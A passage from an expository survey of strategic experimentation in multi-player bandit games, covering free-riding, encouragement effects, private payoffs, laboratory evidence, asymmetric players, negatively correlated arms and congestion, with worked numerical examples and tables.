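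The effect can be small. In the example, the symmetric equilibrium for two players has a cutoff belief of about 0.168, slightly below 0.179 and well above the team's cutoff of 0.125. Larger groups experiment down to lower beliefs and each member's payoff rises, but free-riding also becomes stronger. As with conclusive news, the players slow their experimentation so much that the belief never reaches the equilibrium cutoff.

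With inconclusive news, equilibria in which players take turns are better for everyone than the symmetric equilibrium, even for the player who runs the last experiment, and a finite number of swaps is enough. With conclusive news, the last experimenter is slightly worse off near the end than in the symmetric equilibrium unless the players swap roles infinitely often. When players take turns, a player's payoff can rise as the belief falls, because a lower belief means that the other player's turn is closer.

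Keller and Rady also tried rewarding the last experimenter with a higher payoff after a success. In their numerical example with two players, the last experimenter then keeps experimenting at lower beliefs, but the players stop experimenting together at a higher belief. They conjecture that no equilibrium is best at every belief.

### Breakdowns

With bad news, both conditions for the encouragement effect hold, even if a single breakdown proves that the arm is bad. A quiet period makes everyone more optimistic, so a player who experiments alone can draw the others in without having a success. The others' experiments are then useful to that player, because the arm may still be bad and may break down for someone else first.

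Suppose each project pays a steady 10, and a bad one also breaks down at rate 1, with losses that cancel its earnings on average. The cutoffs for a lone player and for a team are the same as with conclusive successes, but the symmetric equilibrium is different. Two players both use only the risky arm above a belief of 0.344. Below that, they divide their time between the arms, and each is indifferent as before. Solving the indifference condition downward from 0.344 shows that they are willing to experiment at any belief above 0.072, a level at which a lone player would refuse.

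| Lowest belief at which anyone experiments | Conclusive successes | Inconclusive successes | Conclusive breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone player | 0.083 | 0.179 | 0.083 |
| Two players, symmetric equilibrium | 0.083 | 0.168 | 0.072 |
| Team of two | 0.045 | 0.125 | 0.045 |

Free-riding also reduces payoffs much less when the news is bad. At a belief of 0.3, a lone player gets 6.18, each of two players in the symmetric equilibrium gets 6.330, and each member of a team gets 6.333. The equilibrium players get 98% of what they could gain by cooperating, compared with 12% when the news is conclusive successes. At 0.3, both players begin by giving the risky arm about two thirds of their time. If nothing breaks, the belief soon passes 0.344 and both use it fully. With good news, a quiet period instead makes the players less willing to work, so delay leads to more delay.

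With inconclusive breakdowns, one has to calculate the players' payoffs step by step, as in the single-player case.

### Rewards and punishments

In a Markov perfect equilibrium, players can respond only to the belief that past actions led to, not to the actions themselves. This rules out threats, which most cooperation in repeated games depends on. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, allow players to react to the whole history. They divide time into short periods, so that players can change arms only at fixed moments, and study what happens as the periods shorten.

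If the payoffs include some informative continuous noise, as in Bolton and Harris's model, the players can cooperate as well as a team would, because the others threaten to stop if one player shirks. When the belief is close to the team's cutoff, small movements leave it in the region where a lone player would give up, so a player left alone would lose the whole benefit of cooperation.

With Poisson successes, whether the players can cooperate fully depends on how far one success raises the belief. They can if a success at the team's cutoff leaves the belief at or below the lone player's cutoff. An abandoned player would then stop even after the success, so the threat of being abandoned is as strong as it can be. Otherwise the players must stop before the belief falls to the team's cutoff.

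In the example with inconclusive successes, two players can't quite cooperate fully, because a success at the team's cutoff of 0.125 raises the belief to 0.222, above the lone player's cutoff of 0.179. In the best equilibrium, they stop experimenting at 0.130. At that belief, each player's payoff after a success would be 7.14 if they cooperated and 7.04 if the other player had abandoned them, a difference just large enough to deter shirking. With three players, the team's cutoff is 0.096, and a success there raises the belief only to 0.176, below the lone player's cutoff, so full cooperation is possible. Adding a third player makes free-riding more tempting but also strengthens the threat of being abandoned.

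When successes are conclusive, threats can't push experimentation below the lone player's cutoff, because after a success everyone uses the risky arm forever and nobody can be hurt by being left alone. The players can still avoid the slowdown. In the best equilibrium, they all use the risky arm full-time until the belief falls to the lone player's cutoff, and then stop. For project A at a belief of 0.3, this is worth 5.94 to each of two players, compared with 5.76 in the symmetric Markov equilibrium.

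This is less than the 5.96 that equilibria with infinitely many turns can approach. Those equilibria exist only because continuous time has no last moment before a given date. If the players can act only at fixed intervals, however short, someone has the last turn and the equilibrium unravels. Figures above 5.94 therefore depend on the assumption of continuous time, and real players should not expect to reach them.

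Free-riding in these games thus results partly from ruling out threats. How much remains when threats are allowed depends on the news. Hörner and colleagues caution that other ways of dividing time into periods might give different results, and their model excludes breakdowns.

### When results are private

Firms often see what their rivals do but not how well it works. *Strategic experimentation with private payoffs* (Heidhues, Rady and Strack, 2015) compares public and private results in a discrete-time model with conclusive successes. If results are public, players stop experimenting at the same belief as a lone player would, even if a mediator helps them coordinate. If results are private and the players can exchange cheap-talk messages, they can achieve the social optimum if they start out optimistic enough.

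Talk is credible here because a player who knows that the arm is good has no reason to lie about it. Privacy helps because players can postpone their reports. A failure that the other players don't see does not discourage them.

Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, study two players who cannot communicate. They take turns choosing an arm, and each sees the other's choices but not the results. Successes are conclusive, so a player who has had one will always use the risky arm from then on. When one player keeps using the risky arm, the other has to guess whether that player has had a success or is still trying for one.

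For example, suppose each use of the risky arm costs 5, and a good arm pays 12.5 with probability 0.8, so it earns 5 on average after costs. The discount factor is 0.9, and the players initially believe the arm is good with probability 0.3. A social planner would have them try the arm twice before giving up.

With public results, player 1 tries the risky arm once. After a failure the belief is 0.079, below the lone player's cutoff of 0.109, and both players stop. With private results, player 2 doesn't know that player 1 has failed and still has a belief of 0.3. Player 2 could learn the result by waiting to see whether player 1 continues, but here trying the arm is better at any belief above 0.291, so player 2 tries it too. If both fail, both stop. The players run two experiments, as the planner would want.

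A player who has failed might also experiment again as a bluff, so that the other player believes there was a success and keeps experimenting. Renault and colleagues calculate an "encouragement cut-off", the belief at which the cost of one more experiment equals the value of two, the second run by the other player. In the example, a player's belief after one failure is 0.079, below the cut-off of 0.095, so bluffing is not worthwhile.

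Their most general result is that private results lead to at least as much experimentation as public ones in any Nash equilibrium. They obtain sharper bounds for equilibria without randomization in which players draw sensible conclusions, for example that someone who goes back to the safe arm has not had a success. In these equilibria, if the risky arm is bad and the starting belief is above the lone player's cutoff, the number of experiments is between the social optimum minus two and twice the optimum. So the players may experiment too much, which doesn't happen in the equilibria with public results.

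These bounds have a limited range because equilibria of this kind do not always exist. For some starting beliefs close to the lone player's cutoff, the players must randomize, especially if they are very patient. The bounds also depend on the restriction on beliefs. An earlier version of *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) describes Nash equilibria without this restriction in which the players run about 2.3 times the optimal number of experiments. Each player continues because stopping early would mean never learning what the other has found.

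The results also depend on players acting at fixed intervals. In continuous time, they could communicate without losing payoff by switching arms back and forth in an instant and using the pattern as a code.

### What people do in the laboratory

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, had 100 students in Sydney play the game of Keller and colleagues in groups of two or three. The safe arm paid 10 per second. A good risky arm paid 2,500 at random times, once every 100 seconds on average, for an average of 25 per second. The starting belief that the risky arm was good was 0.5. To replace discounting, each game ended at a random moment, after 120 seconds on average. The students could switch arms at any time and saw what the others in their group did and earned.

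In half the groups, all members had risky arms of the same quality, so each could learn from the others. In the other half, the control groups, each member's arm was good or bad independently, so the others' results were irrelevant. There were ten groups of each size and type, and each group played six games. The random events were the same in both halves, so luck does not explain the differences between them.

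With these numbers, a myopic player stops playing the risky arm at a belief of 0.4, a lone player at 0.233, a team of two at 0.103 and a team of three at 0.054. In any Markov perfect equilibrium, at least one player free-rides when the belief is between 0.233 and about 0.34 with two players, or 0.36 with three, but nobody does in the best equilibrium with punishments.

| | Two players, same arm | Two players, control | Three players, same arm | Three players, control |
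|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time on the risky arm, free-riding region | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Share of players who used a single cutoff | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Share of time with exactly one player experimenting | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Switches between arms per player | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Average payoff | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

The students free-rode, using the risky arm much less when they could learn from others. They did so even at the same beliefs, so the faster learning in those groups isn't the whole explanation. They also earned more in these groups, although the difference for groups of two is only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Eye-tracking showed that they looked at their partners' payoffs far more often when these were informative.

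Students in groups with a common arm also seem to have taken turns. They switched back and forth between the arms, and often one experimented while the others watched. Students in the control groups mostly used the risky arm until some point and then stopped, as theory recommends for a lone player. The common-arm groups' behavior looks more like the Markov equilibria than like the best equilibrium with punishments, in which everyone would follow the lone player's cutoff. Hoelzemann and Klein find this puzzling, because the best equilibrium is simpler and has a higher expected payoff. But the difference is small. For two players, the expected payoff is 1,699 in the best equilibrium and at most 1,691 in the Markov equilibria. Players who all follow the same cutoff must also trust one another not to shirk, whereas those who take turns can see whether the other is doing their part.

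The details fit the theory less well. In groups with a common arm, students used the risky arm only 63% to 68% of the time at beliefs where every theory predicts they will always use it. The gap between these groups and the control groups was almost as large at these beliefs as at those where theory predicts free-riding, and for groups of three it was slightly larger. Some of what looks like strategic free-riding may therefore be a general tendency to let others experiment. Hoelzemann and Klein find that free-riding is concentrated where theory predicts it in groups of two, but not in groups of three.

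The control groups also made mistakes that partly offset each other. With two players, they spent 82% of their time on the risky arm overall, exactly as theory predicts for those games. But these groups used it only 90% of the time when they should always have used it, and between 66% and 70% of the time at beliefs below the lone player's cutoff, when they should never have used it. This overuse is the opposite of the under-exploration that Hudja and Woods found.

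Hoelzemann and Klein found no encouragement effect. At beliefs below the lone player's cutoff, students with a common arm experimented less than the control groups. The theory predicts no encouragement effect when successes are conclusive, so this result doesn't show whether people respond to encouragement where the theory predicts it. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest repeating the experiment with inconclusive successes. The calculation above suggests that the effect could be hard to detect in a group of two, where the symmetric equilibrium lowers the stopping belief only from 0.179 to 0.168. Conclusive breakdowns should give a clearer test, because free-riding then lowers the players' payoffs very little.

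## Players whose risky arms differ or who compete for an arm

The players in the last section all had the same risky arm and the same safe payoff, so they all had the same index. Real rivals often differ. For example, one oil company drills faster than its neighbor, two laboratories back hypotheses that can't both be right, or two workers want help from a manager who has time for only one. Ranking such players by their single-player indices sometimes predicts who will experiment longest and at what belief experimentation will end. It is much worse at predicting how long the other players will experiment, and in some of these games a player uses the safe arm even though her own risky arm has a much higher index.

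### One firm learns faster

In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2020) study two players whose risky arms are either both good or both bad, but whose successes arrive at different rates. In one version of their model, a good arm pays both players the same on average, so only the speed of learning differs.

Suppose two oil companies explore neighboring fields. A good field pays 10 per unit of time, a bad one pays nothing, and the safe alternative pays 5, with r = 0.1. Successes on a good field arrive at rate 1 for the fast firm and 0.1 for the slow one, as with projects A and B. Each firm sees the other's results, so they share one belief p.

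Alone, the fast firm would stop at a belief of 0.083 and the slow firm at 0.333, just as a single firm would with A and B. The slow firm gives up first, as the index predicts, but it gives up much earlier than it would without the fast firm.

As with identical players, a firm joins a neighbor who is already experimenting only if its payoff is above a threshold. The neighbor's experiments are now worth λ_other/λ_own times as much as the firm's own, so the threshold is

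s + (λ_other/λ_own)(s − 10p).

For the slow firm the ratio is 10. At a belief of 0.4 its threshold is 15, which is more than even a good field pays, so it prefers to watch. It joins in only when the belief is above 0.480, slightly below the myopic cutoff of 0.5.

| Belief at which each firm stops | Alone | In equilibrium | As a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow firm | 0.333 | 0.480 | 0.461 |
| Fast firm | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.045 |

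If the firms start at a belief of 0.6 and find nothing, the slow firm explores for 0.44 units of time, compared with 11 if it were alone. Most of this reduction is efficient, since a team that maximized the firms' total payoff would also stop the slow firm early and leave the exploring to the fast one. The larger inefficiency comes at the end, when the fast firm stops at the cutoff it would use alone and ignores the value of its results to the other firm.

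At a belief of 0.3, the slow firm's index is 4.6, so it would take the safe payoff of 5 if it were alone. In equilibrium it gets 6.12 by watching the fast firm, which gets 5.72.

### Why the rates must differ enough

In this equilibrium each firm follows a cutoff. Keller and colleagues proved that no such equilibrium exists when the players are identical. This is because of what happens at the belief where the second player joins in.

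With rates of 1 and 0.1, the slow firm joins at 0.480, where the fast firm's payoff is 6.67. This exceeds the fast firm's threshold of 5.02, which is low because the fast firm gains little by waiting for a slow neighbor's experiments. The fast firm therefore keeps experimenting, and both cutoffs hold.

If the slower rate is 0.9 instead, the slower firm joins at a belief of 0.369, where the faster firm's payoff of 6.07 is below its threshold of 6.18. The faster firm would rather stop and watch, so it does not follow a cutoff strategy. It uses the safe arm at some beliefs above 0.369 and the risky arm again at lower ones.

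As the slower rate falls, the slower firm joins at higher beliefs and the faster firm's threshold drops. In the example, a cutoff equilibrium exists if the slower rate is at most about 0.86. Das and colleagues prove that such a limit always exists, and that the same is true if the firms learn equally fast but earn different amounts from a good arm.

When the cutoff equilibrium exists, it gives the firms a higher total payoff than any other Markov perfect equilibrium. In all of these equilibria, experimentation stops at the belief where the fast firm would stop if it were alone, and the total amount of experimentation is the same when each firm's time is weighted by its arrival rate. But in the other equilibria, the slow firm sometimes experiments alone for a short time, which delays learning. It may do so even at a belief of 0.2, where its index is only 3.3, because it knows that the fast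 firm will soon take over.

Das and colleagues derive a testable prediction but do not test it. If the technology gap between multinational and local oil companies is widest in developing countries, local firms there should more often wait to enter until a multinational has struck oil.

### One firm has more to lose

Two firms can also have identical risky arms but different safe payoffs. Their risky arms then have the same index, but each firm compares it with a different safe payoff. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric safe options*, again find that a cutoff equilibrium exists if and only if the difference in safe payoffs is large enough. The firm with the higher safe payoff experiments less.

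Suppose a startup has a safe payoff of 5, an established firm has one of 8, and both can try a project like A. Alone, the startup would stop at a belief of 0.083 and the established firm at 0.267. At a belief of 0.3, A's index is 8.25, so the established firm would try the project if it were alone. If the startup is already working on the project, the established firm joins in only when the belief is above 0.68. If the startup's safe payoff is 5, the established firm's need only be about 5.3 for both firms to follow cutoffs.

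Das and colleagues offer this to explain why startups rather than market leaders often produce new technology. The explanation depends on the leader profiting as much from the startup's discovery as from its own. If the startup could patent the discovery, the leader would have less reason to wait.

### When one player's good news is the other's bad news

In Klein and Rady (2010), *Negatively Correlated Bandits*, two players know that exactly one of them has a good risky arm. In one of the paper's examples, either a virus or a bacterium causes a disease. One company looks for a drug against the virus and another for a drug against the bacterium, so a success for one proves that the other is targeting the wrong cause.

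Let p be the probability that player 1's arm is good, so player 2's arm is good with probability 1 − p. If only player 1 experiments and nothing happens, p falls and player 2 becomes more optimistic. If both experiment and nothing happens, p stays the same.

The players' behavior depends on the ratio of a good arm's payoff to the safe payoff, which Klein and Rady call the stakes. The table shows the three cases for a good arm that pays 10, with λ = 1 and r = 0.1. A player's belief here is the probability that their own arm is good.

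| Safe payoff | Lone player's cutoff | Myopic cutoff | In equilibrium, a player experiments if | In the efficient policy, a player experiments if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 (low stakes) | 0.633 | 0.95 | own belief is above 0.633 | own belief is above 0.633 |
| 8 (intermediate) | 0.267 | 0.8 | the players' shared switching point assigns the belief to that player | own belief is above 0.463 |
| 4 (high stakes) | 0.057 | 0.4 | own belief is at least 0.4 | own belief is above 0.293 |

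When the stakes are low, the players never want to experiment at the same time, so neither can free-ride, and each follows the Gittins index as if alone. If p is between 0.367 and 0.633, neither player experiments, which is efficient.

With high stakes, the players ignore the index and behave myopically. At p = 0.35, player 1's index is 8.56, more than twice the safe payoff, but player 1 waits while player 2 experiments. After about 0.2 units of time without a success, p reaches 0.4 and player 1 starts experimenting too.

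Player 1 behaves this way despite having so much to learn because, while both players are experimenting, the information from player 1's own experiments has no value to player 1. Player 1 will use the risky arm forever if it is good and until player 2's first success if it is bad. Player 1's own results don't change either plan, since a success only confirms what player 1 is already doing, and silence on both arms leaves the belief unchanged. Player 1 should therefore use the risky arm only if it gives a higher payoff right now.

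With intermediate stakes, one player at a time experiments until p reaches a switching point, and then both experiment until one succeeds. With a safe payoff of 8, any switching point from 0.267 to 0.733 gives an equilibrium. If the switching point is 0.3 and p is 0.4, player 1 experiments and player 2 watches, although player 2's arm has the higher index (9.43 against 8.80). Both indices are above 8, so each player would experiment if alone. The indices don't determine which of these equilibria the players will choose. There are also equilibria without cutoff strategies, in which the players swap roles several times.

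### Why the players still find out the truth

Klein and Rady prove that in every Markov perfect equilibrium of this game, the players are as likely to learn the truth in the long run as under the efficient policy. When the two arms are of the same type, the players become pessimistic together and stop too soon. In this game they can't both be pessimistic, because their beliefs add up to one. If the lone player's cutoff is below one half, which in the example means a safe payoff below 9.17, at least one player is always willing to experiment.

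Free-riding can still delay the discovery, but for every starting belief there is an equilibrium in which the expected delay is less than a third of the time the efficient policy would take. The best equilibrium always gives the players more than half of the possible gain over the safe payoff, and at least 86% in the cases that Klein and Rady calculated. If the safe payoff is between about 6.1 and 9.17, each starting belief has an efficient equilibrium, although which one depends on the belief.

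Klein and Rady suggest that adversarial arrangements, such as lawsuits, may therefore suit a society that cares a great deal about uncovering the truth. This conclusion weakens if both sides may be wrong. For example, a genetic defect might cause the disease, in which case both companies will fail. When Klein and Rady allow for this, the players may give up without an answer, but in some equilibria they are no more likely to do so than under the efficient policy.

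The myopic behavior depends on the players learning equally fast. Suppose successes pay 10 each and the safe payoff is 4, but good news arrives at rate 1 for player 1 and 0.5 for player 2. While both work, silence now counts against player 1's arm, since it would have been the more likely to succeed by now. Player 1's own experiments can therefore change what player 1 does later, so they have some value. Against a rival who is experimenting, the best cutoff for player 1 is

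(r + λ2)s/[(r + λ1)λ1h − (λ1 − λ2)s],

where h is the payment per success. This gives 0.267, compared with the myopic cutoff of 0.4.

### Letting each player work on either project

The two drug companies can't test each other's hypotheses. *Strategic Learning in Teams* (Klein, 2010) gives each player a safe arm and both risky arms, exactly one of which is good. For example, two researchers on the same team could each test either hypothesis, and both would benefit from the answer.

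Unless the stakes are very low, the efficient policy is for both players to work on the hypothesis that is more likely to be true, and to split their effort equally if the two are equally likely. In the example with λ = 1 and r = 0.1, this policy is efficient as long as the safe payoff is below 9.55. Above that, a team should not experiment when the two hypotheses are about equally likely.

Klein proves that the efficient policy is an equilibrium if and only if

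g/s ≥ 4(r + λ)/(2r + 3λ),

where g is the payoff from the good arm. With g = 10, the right side is 1.375, so the safe payoff can be at most 7.27.

The condition comes from the case where both hypotheses are equally likely, which is when a player is most tempted to stop. Each player then earns 5 until the first success, which arrives at rate 1, and 10 from then on. This is worth 9.55. The two players learn equally fast, so a player will work alongside the other only if this payoff is at least s + (s − 5), which means s is at most 7.27.

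Each risky arm has an index of 9.17 at even odds, so a lone player with a safe payoff of 8 would experiment. With two players and the same safe payoff, the threshold at even odds is 11, and each player would rather leave the work to the other. The index ranks the two risky arms correctly, since the more likely hypothesis has the higher index, but it doesn't show whether a player will work on that hypothesis or wait.

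| Safe payoff | What a team would do | What the players do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7.27 | Learn the truth | The same, in an efficient equilibrium |
| 7.27 to 9.17 | Learn the truth | Learn the truth, but too slowly |
| 9.17 to 9.55 | Learn the truth | May stop before they know |
| Above 9.55 | May stop before it knows | May stop before they know |

(The second row covers equilibria in which the players' payoffs vary continuously with the belief. The third describes Klein's symmetric equilibrium.)

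Free-riding can thus cause inefficiency at low safe payoffs when each player is tied to one project, and at high safe payoffs when both can work on either. In the first game, a player whose project looks weak may prefer the safe arm even if it pays little, while in the second a low safe payoff leaves no one a good reason to use it. Access to both projects is also valuable in itself. With a safe payoff of 5 and even odds, two players who experiment each have a value of 9.55 if they can switch projects and 7.27 if they can't, since the one with the wrong project has to settle for the safe arm.

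### Partly related projects and hidden results

Most projects are neither identical nor opposite. *On Games of Strategic Experimentation* (Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille, 2010) covers cases where a success on one arm makes the other more or less likely to be good. Players see either each other's results or only whether the other has quit. Quitting is final. This simplifies the analysis but rules out the usual form of free-riding, because a player who has left can't come back after the other succeeds.

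The main result depends only on whether an event on the other side is good or bad news.

| | Players see each other's results | Players see only who has quit |
|---|---|---|
| Arms tend to be of the same type | The other's success is good news | The other's exit is bad news |
| Arms tend to be of opposite types | The other's success is bad news | The other's exit is good news |

If an event on one player's side is bad news for the other, each player quits at the same belief as a lone player would. A player about to quit would stay a moment longer only for the chance that something happens to make continuing worthwhile. The player's own success would do that, but an event on the other side would only make quitting more attractive. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the marginal value of the other player's information is zero.

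If events are good news, the other player's results are a reason to stay, so players may continue at beliefs where a lone player would quit. In this model an arm pays nothing until its first success and then pays steadily. Suppose a successful arm is worth 100 in total, the safe arm is worth 50, λ = 1 and r = 0.1. A lone player with belief p expects to gain 50p per unit of time from a success and loses 5 per unit of time by postponing the safe payoff, so the player quits when p falls to 0.1.

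Now suppose that two such arms are certain to be of the same type and that results are public. If one player succeeds, the other learns that their own arm is good. That arm may still take a while to pay, but it is now worth 90.9, which is 40.9 more than the safe arm. As long as each player expects the other to stay, both can continue until the belief p falls to 0.055, where 90.9p = 5. If one player left, the other would be alone again and would leave too.

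Even when players use the same cutoff as a lone player, they can stop at a different time. Suppose that at most one of two arms is good, that each is good with probability 1/3, and that results are public. A lone player would reach the cutoff of 0.1 after 1.50 units of time without a success. When both players experiment, each one's failures make the other more optimistic about their own arm. This partly offsets the effect of the other's own failures, so without a success each player reaches 0.1 only after 2.08 units of time.

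Here, when exit is final and the arms are of the same type, players can keep experimenting below the cutoff for a lone player only if results are public. In the game of Renault and colleagues, by contrast, private results never reduce experimentation.

### Competing for one safe arm

In the models so far, players affect one another only through information. *Strategic Experimentation with Congestion* (Thomas 2021) studies two players who each have a private risky arm but share one safe arm, which only one can use at a time. The private arms are independent, so neither player learns about her own arm from the other's results.

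An early version, *Experimentation with Congestion* (Thomas, 2011), describes two workers who have separate tasks and share one manager. The manager's help guarantees a worker a moderate result, but the manager can help only one worker at a time. Suppose that working alone pays 10 per unit of time if the worker is good at her task and nothing otherwise, and that working with help pays 5. With λ = 1 and r = 0.1, a worker who had the manager to herself would ask for help when the probability she assigned to being good at her task fell to 0.083.

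If a worker who asks for help can never go back to working alone, the manager should let both try for longer than this. Giving help to one worker takes away the other's fallback. If the two workers have equal prospects, the manager should step in when their beliefs reach 0.048.

The workers themselves do the opposite. A worker who doesn't get the help is left with her own task, which is worth 10p. Once her belief falls below 0.5, this is less than 5 and she would take the help if she could, so the other worker has to ask before then. Suppose the beliefs start at 0.8 and 0.6. After 1.39 units of time without a success, the first worker's belief has fallen to 0.5 and the second's to 0.27. The second worker asks for help then, although alone she would wait until her belief fell to 0.083. If the two start with equal beliefs above 0.5, they both want help as soon as the belief reaches 0.5, as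 if they were completely myopic.

### Why a player may take the safe arm first

When players can leave the shared arm and return to their own, the more optimistic player takes the shared arm first. Thomas (2010), in the working-paper version of *Strategic Experimentation with Congestion*, proves this for the unique Markov perfect equilibrium. The paper also finds that this player takes the shared arm at a belief where even a myopic player without a rival would prefer her own arm. By doing so, she gives up both current payoff and information.

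Her reason is that her rival must experiment while she occupies the shared arm. If he succeeds, he will never want the shared arm again, and she can return to her own arm with the shared arm as a safe fallback for the rest of the game. Thomas calls this benefit a strategic option value. The shared arm's usual index equals its payoff of 5, so it leaves out this benefit.

In the example, suppose that her belief is 0.6, her rival's is 0.5, and he will take the shared arm for good if she doesn't. Her own arm pays 6 per unit of time on average and has an index of 9.43, so a lone player would use it. But it is worth 7.37 only if she can fall back on the shared arm later, and 6 if she can't.

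If she takes the shared arm first, she gives up 1 per unit of time. The rival succeeds at rate 0.5, and each success would raise her payoff by 1.37 for ever, which at r = 0.1 is worth 13.7. The expected benefit of 6.9 per unit of time is far above the cost. It declines as the rival keeps failing, and she should leave when

5 + 13.7q = 6,

where q is the belief about the rival's arm. This happens at q = 0.073, after 2.5 units of time. The chance that he succeeds before then is 46%. Her payoff from this plan is 6.43, compared with 6 if she lets him have the shared arm.

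The left side of the equation works like a corrected index for the shared arm. It is the safe payoff plus a term for the chance that occupying the arm will remove the competition for it. The player compares this total with what her own arm is worth without a fallback. Unlike a Gittins index, the total depends on the states of the other arms. It rises with the rival's prospects and depends on the player's belief about her own arm, because a player who is nearly sure of her own arm has little use for a fallback. If her rival's belief is 0.5, she should take the shared arm first whenever her own belief is at most about 0.8.

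If the rival is still unsuccessful when q reaches 0.073, she goes back to her own arm and he takes the shared one. His belief is then below the lone cutoff, so he will never give up the shared arm, and she knows this when she leaves. In a standard bandit problem with a safe arm, a player who switches from a risky arm to the safe one never goes back. Here she returns to her own arm with the same belief about it as before, because only her rival's prospects have changed.

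A manager who could reassign help at any time would never use it this way. The early version shows that help should always go to the worker with the lower belief, who also has the lower index. The best time to step in still depends on both workers, and it matches the cutoff for a lone worker only when the other worker has already succeeded. According to the working paper, the shared arm also has a strategic option value when its own quality is uncertain.
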